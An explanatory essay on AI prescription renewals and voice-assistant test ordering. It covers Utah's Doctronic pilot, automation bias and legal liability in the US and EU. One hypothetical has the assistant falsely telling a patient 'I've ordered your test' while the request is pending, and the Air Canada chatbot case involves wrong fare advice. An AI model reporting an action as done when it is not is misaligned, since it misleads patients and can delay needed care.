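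Clinicians' time is also scarce. The Utah Department of Commerce says most of the state's counties have a shortage of mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 people without adequate care. Renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity, according to the department's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), so saving even a little time on each one would add up. These figures don't show that AI renewals free doctors to see more patients, and the state hadn't yet measured this in the program's first months.

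The research on automation bias also helps the case for lighter review. If clinicians sign flawed drafts without reading them properly, requiring their signature on every order delays patients without protecting them much. A clinic may do better to have clinicians review a quarter of the orders carefully.

### The case against

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that patients who keep refilling a prescription without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that nobody had consulted it before the pilot started. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

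The board argues that review catches the software's mistakes and also gives a doctor a chance to reconsider the patient's care. This applies to tests as well. If Jo asks for a third cholesterol test in a year, each request might meet the protocol's conditions, but a doctor might guess that Jo is worried, perhaps because a brother has had a heart attack. In that case, a conversation would help Jo more than another test.

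State officials replied that the software already has to ask about side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the drug still works, and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. They refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer in April 2026, but it won't apply once the pilot reaches the second stage, which was the critics' main objection. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

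The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test an AI system the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo. By this standard, a repeat cholesterol test is a good candidate for a protocol, with a clinician reviewing the order before the appointment, because the conditions are easy to check, an unnecessary test does little harm, and there is usually time to cancel. A clinician should first approve each order for an HIV test, a genetic test or any test for new symptoms, because the wrong test could delay a diagnosis and a patient can't unlearn a genetic result.

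## Who is liable when an order goes wrong

A patient harmed by a wrong or late test can't sue the assistant, because software isn't a legal person. The patient has to show that a person or organization is responsible, which could be the clinician, the clinic, the assistant's maker, or the company that supplies the smart speaker or the speech recognition.

Courts have published few decisions about injuries from health-care AI. Mello and Guha's 2024 review of the subject in the *New England Journal of Medicine* relied largely on cases about ordinary software. Any prediction of how a judge would treat a test ordered by voice therefore has to rest on general rules, which vary by state in the United States.

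### What the patient has to prove

Most claims would be for negligence. The patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused harm the law compensates. A clinician's standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent colleague in the same field would have done. The patient usually needs an expert witness to establish that standard, and a bad outcome alone does not prove negligence.

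A clinic is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if its managers did nothing wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. It is also liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing a voice assistant without testing it on patients' accents. A voice assistant isn't an employee, so vicarious liability doesn't obviously cover its mistakes, and the patient would normally have to show that the staff or the clinic was at fault.

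Product liability allows a claim against the maker of a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. In many US states, a patient who claims the design was defective must show that a safer one was practical. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product, because the rules were developed for physical goods. Some have let such claims proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that the design of hospital ordering software caused a patient's brain damage. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI. Neither court decided that the software was defective.

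| Claim | Usual defendant | What the patient has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Medical negligence | The clinician, and the clinic as employer | A competent colleague would have acted differently and prevented the harm |
| The clinic's own negligence | The clinic | It chose, set up or supervised the assistant carelessly, and this caused the harm |
| US product liability | The maker, sometimes the platform | The software is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
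| Negligent misstatement | Whoever runs the assistant | It carelessly gave false information, and the patient reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss |

### The assistant mishears the test

Suppose Jo Smith has started a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Jo's doctor recommends a blood test in two weeks, so Jo asks the clinic's phone assistant for a potassium test. The speech recogniser transcribes this as "calcium". The clinic's protocol covers both tests, so nobody reviews the order. The calcium result is normal, and the clinic tells Jo so. Ten days later, Jo is in hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm.

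Jo's best claim is probably against the clinic, which knew that a potassium result was due and didn't notice that it never arrived. Jo still has to prove causation. If Jo's potassium was high on the day of the test, the right order would have led the doctor to change the drug in time. If it was normal, the mistake led to a needless calcium test but didn't cause the hospital stay.

The doctor who wrote the protocol could also be liable if a competent colleague would have excluded tests that monitor a risky drug or would have followed up on the missing result. That claim is harder to make if the clinic had assigned follow-up to somebody else.

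A single misheard word would not be enough for Jo to hold the maker liable, because every recogniser makes mistakes. The lack of a read-back would be better evidence of a defect, since one is easy to add and would probably have exposed the error. A high error rate for speakers with Jo's accent would also help Jo's case, particularly if the maker knew about it and didn't warn the clinic. But if the clinic had switched off the read-back to shorten calls, much of the blame would shift back to the clinic.

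The platform is the hardest party to sue. A company that supplies speech recognition to thousands of businesses may not know that one of them uses it for medical orders. A component supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. Terms that prohibit medical use would strengthen the platform's defence.

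In California, none of these defendants could argue in their defence that the AI acted alone. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law's definition of AI includes systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). This clearly covers a language model and probably covers a recogniser that turns speech into text.

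Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban creates no new right to compensation, and Jo would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the bill alongside the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame one another. The maker could argue that the clinic should have reviewed the order, though the ban prevents it from arguing that the model decided by itself.

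### The clinician signs without reading

If the assistant sends the calcium order to Dr Patel, who signs it within three seconds, the signature makes it Dr Patel's order. A court would be unlikely to accept as a defence that the software wrote it, because a competent doctor reads an order before signing it.

Jo must also prove that reading the draft would have made a difference. If it showed "calcium" beside the reason "new blood pressure drug, check potassium", a careful doctor would have caught the error. If it showed only "calcium, routine", a careful doctor might also have signed it. In that case Dr Patel was careless but didn't cause the harm, and the better claim is against whoever designed the approval screen. The case could therefore depend on the log of what Dr Patel saw.

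If Dr Patel is an employee, the clinic is vicariously liable. The clinic may also be negligent itself if it expected doctors to clear two hundred drafts in an hour. The maker would argue that Dr Patel's signature broke the chain of causation. But one person's carelessness doesn't usually excuse another's earlier carelessness if it was foreseeable, and doctors in experiments have sent flawed AI drafts unchanged, which makes it easy to foresee here. The maker has a stronger argument against a claim that it failed to warn Jo, because American law lets the makers of many medical products warn the clinician instead of the patient.

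Legal scholars have mostly studied a related situation, in which AI gives a doctor advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that doctors are safest from liability when they provide standard care, whatever the AI recommends. In their view, current law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

Experiments with members of the public acting as jurors broadly support the first point. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI system advised a doctor on a drug dose. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of being judged liable, but rejecting advice to depart from it gave no similar protection. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if AI had flagged it, but less so if they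 were told what share of the AI's warnings were false. By the same logic, an automated warning beside the calcium order would make Dr Patel's signature harder to defend, but less so if the jury learned that most of the system's warnings were false. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate, so these studies are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### The gate blocks or delays a needed test

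Jo notices blood in the toilet and asks for a bowel cancer test. A faulty rule marks the request as a duplicate, or the request waits three months in the queue of a doctor who has left the clinic. By the time Jo gets the test, the cancer has spread.

Holding the request isn't negligent in itself if the law requires an authorised person's signature, but leaving it unread for three months very probably is. The clinic is the main defendant because it had accepted Jo as a patient and was responsible for its queue. If the faulty rule came with the product, Jo could also sue the maker. An individual doctor is liable only if the request was that doctor's responsibility. A company whose smart speaker merely declines to order medical tests probably owes Jo no duty to arrange one.

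Proving causation may be harder than proving carelessness. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients like Jo survive if they get the test promptly, and 55 survive after a three-month delay. If Jo dies, Jo is one of the 45 who don't survive the delay, and 15 of those would have lived with a prompt test. The chance that the delay caused Jo's death is

15 / 45 = 33%

The usual standard is more than 50%, so Jo's family would lose. Some states, including Massachusetts, instead compensate for the lost chance of survival. Jo's chance fell by 15 percentage points, so if full compensation were $1 million, the family would receive $150,000. The stricter rule doesn't always protect clinics, because a large enough drop in survival would make them liable for the full amount.

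#### When the assistant says the wrong thing

Suppose the assistant had also told Jo, "I've ordered your test," while the request was still pending. Jo might have seen another doctor if the assistant had told the truth. The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerns this kind of false statement.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that Moffatt claimed $880 and that, in the tribunal's summary, the airline in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument and found that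 Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Air Canada's website had the correct policy on another page, but the tribunal held that customers don't have to check one part of a site against another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today. A clinic could expect a similar ruling if its assistant told patients that their tests were ordered, but "requests are subject to approval" appeared only in its terms of service.

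The case has limited authority, though. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court. In a message to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The case also concerned a small sum of money and bad information, whereas a medical claim would involve injury, expert evidence and perhaps an action the assistant took. American courts don't have to follow the decision, but they would probably agree that a company can't treat its own chatbot as a separate party.

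### What a confirmation is worth in law

If an assistant reads an order back and Jo says "yes", the recording is evidence of what Jo wanted and what the software understood. It helps the clinic and the assistant's maker show that they took reasonable care. It can also lower Jo's compensation, because many states reduce damages by the patient's share of the fault.

The assistant had asked, "That's a calcium test, is that right?" and Jo had agreed. Suppose a jury values the harm from the missed potassium test at $200,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the maker and 10% to Jo. Jo would receive $180,000. Jo's lawyer would argue that patients can't be expected to know which mineral matters, and that a better question would have mentioned the blood pressure drug.

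A "yes" doesn't prove that Jo understood the medical risks, and it can't replace a signature from an authorised person. Its effect on purchases is more definite.

#### Undoing a mistake made with software

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for electronic contracts and records. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 10 lets a person undo some mistakes made when dealing with a company's automated software, which the Act calls an electronic agent. Arizona's version is in Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. The conditions are that:

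- an individual made the error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent
- the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it
- on learning of the error, the individual promptly told the other side about it and said that they didn't intend to be bound
- the individual took reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroyed it if instructed to
- the individual hadn't used it or benefited from it

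Suppose Jo means to order two COVID-19 home kits but says "ten", and the assistant charges for ten without reading the order back. Jo can undo the purchase by telling the seller promptly and returning the kits unopened, but would probably lose that right by using one.

If the assistant says, "That's ten kits for $90. Is that right?" and waits for an answer, Jo has had an opportunity to correct the mistake and can't rely on this rule. The law therefore gives companies a reason to add a confirmation step, and the drafters suggest a confirmation screen for this purpose in their official comments. A bare "Shall I order the kits?" is less likely to count, since it gives Jo no chance to notice the wrong number. A court would have to decide whether a fast read-back with a short time limit is enough.

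The rule covers only errors that Jo makes. If Jo says "two" and the recogniser transcribes "ten", the ordinary law of contract and mistake applies instead. That may be better for Jo, who never offered to buy ten. The rule is also written for software that belongs to the other side, so it may not help Jo if Jo's own AI shopping assistant places the wrong order with a pharmacy.

A blood test fits these conditions badly. Jo can cancel an appointment, but a blood draw can't be undone, and reading the result may count as a benefit. Section 10 also only undoes the transaction and doesn't compensate Jo for an injury. A company can't remove this limited protection through its terms of service, as the District of Columbia's text in Justia's *Section 28-4909* shows.

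### New rules in Europe

European patients will soon find it easier to sue the maker. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a recent correction moved this date by one day. The directive settles whether liability without fault extends to software, a question that still divides American courts. An earlier text, the European Union's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), already stated that it should.

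Jo would have to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not carelessness. A misheard word wouldn't automatically be a defect, since the test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Proving a defect in a language model could be very expensive, so the directive adds new presumptions and rights to disclosure, according to Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive*. If a maker disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for different accents, the court can presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Jo has shown that what she needs to prove is likely.

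Makers can be liable for psychological harm, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), and can't exclude their liability by contract. The directive covers defective products, not poor medical judgement, so Jo's claim against Dr Patel would still depend on national law.

By September, only three countries had finished writing the directive into national law, and twelve more had draft legislation (Baird, 2026). A patient's rights may therefore depend for a while on the country as well as on when the maker put the assistant on the market.

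#### The duty to design for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

An approval screen that showed Dr Patel only "calcium, routine" and a large "sign" button would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. But the article doesn't require a signature on every order. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a maker could satisfy much of it with training and good design while tired doctors still missed mistakes.

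The duty hasn't started yet. The European Union postponed it in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It now applies from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. An assistant that orders tests would come under the 2028 date if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, while one that triages emergency patients could come under the 2027 date. Software that only books appointments may not be high-risk.

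The Commission could also narrow Article 14 before it takes effect. The same amendment allows the Commission to limit several duties, including this one, where product law already gives equal or better protection, and requires it to set out the details by 2 August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* names medical devices among the sectors this could affect.

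Article 14 doesn't entitle Jo to compensation, but it could help Jo claim it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, Jo's lawyer could argue that a poor approval screen breaks such a requirement.

### When the assistant is a medical device

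In the United States, FDA regulates some medical software as a device. Its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and isn't binding. Congress has exempted software that supports a clinician's decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a laboratory result
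3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

Congress separately exempted software for a clinic's administration, such as scheduling. The probable results for Jo's assistant are:

| What the assistant does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Passes Jo's request to the clinic | Administrative, so not a device |
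| Warns Dr Patel that Jo had the same test last week | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Advises Jo to have a cholesterol test | A device, because it advises a patient, although FDA may choose not to enforce its rules if the risk is low |
| Decides by itself that Jo needs a test and orders it | Probably a device, because it replaces a clinician's judgement |

In January, FDA relaxed its guidance on software that offers a single recommendation. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the previous guidance required software to offer several options. FDA now says it won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A draft order for one test could therefore qualify. Software for urgent decisions still can't, because the clinician has no time to check its reasoning.

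The guidance was written mainly for software that advises, so it barely covers software that acts. In August FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper rates a function by what it does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A routine cholesterol order would presumably rank low on consequences, and one that delayed a cancer diagnosis would rank high.

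Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that FDA would test whether agents stop at "human checkpoints before irreversible actions". FDA also considers that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction to a patient less directive. The discussion paper is not guidance and changes no rules. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

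A device's FDA status also affects lawsuits. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that went through FDA's most demanding approval process, but generally not over those that FDA cleared because they resemble an existing device. Innolitics reports that UpDoc, a clinician-supervised product built on a language model, was cleared this way in December 2025. Clearance would give a maker evidence that it had been careful, but probably not immunity.

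### Whom the signature protects

People who favour a required signature argue that it gives one person both the power to stop a bad order and a reason to use it. Dr Patel knows Jo, can ask questions that the rules don't cover, and could lose money and perhaps a licence by signing carelessly. The signature also gives Jo someone to sue who is easy to identify and usually insured. Without it, Jo might face a clinic, a software company and a speech recognition supplier that all blame one another, each with technical evidence that Jo can't afford to challenge.

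Critics reply that holding people responsible for a system they can't control protects nobody. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A doctor who has 30 seconds per draft and a screen that hides the patient's reason nearly fits this description. Clinicians in experiments missed many errors that researchers had planted in AI drafts, so a signature may do little to prevent a bad order even if it largely determines who is liable.

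The maker benefits from the clinician's signature in several ways. It can argue in court that a professional approved the order, which AB 316 still allows. Its licence may also require the clinic to cover the maker's losses, a term that Mello and Guha advise hospitals to look for when they buy AI. And a clinician's independent review helps keep the software outside FDA's device rules. Cooley objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. That criticism is fair, but the more recent experiments with doctors suggest that the concern is justified.

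Liability should depend mostly on the conditions under which the clinician signs. If Dr Patel has two minutes, can see Jo's own words and can refuse without having to justify the delay to a manager, it is reasonable to hold Dr Patel responsible for an obvious mistake. If the clinic allows only ten seconds, it should bear most of the cost, because it chose the pace. If the assistant misheard a word and nobody could have spotted the error on the screen, the maker is in the best position to prevent the next one. A clinic can write some of this into its contract by making the maker pay for errors that the approval screen didn't reveal. Dr Patel can't negotiate those terms alone, which is a good reason for the clinic to do it before anyone has to sign.
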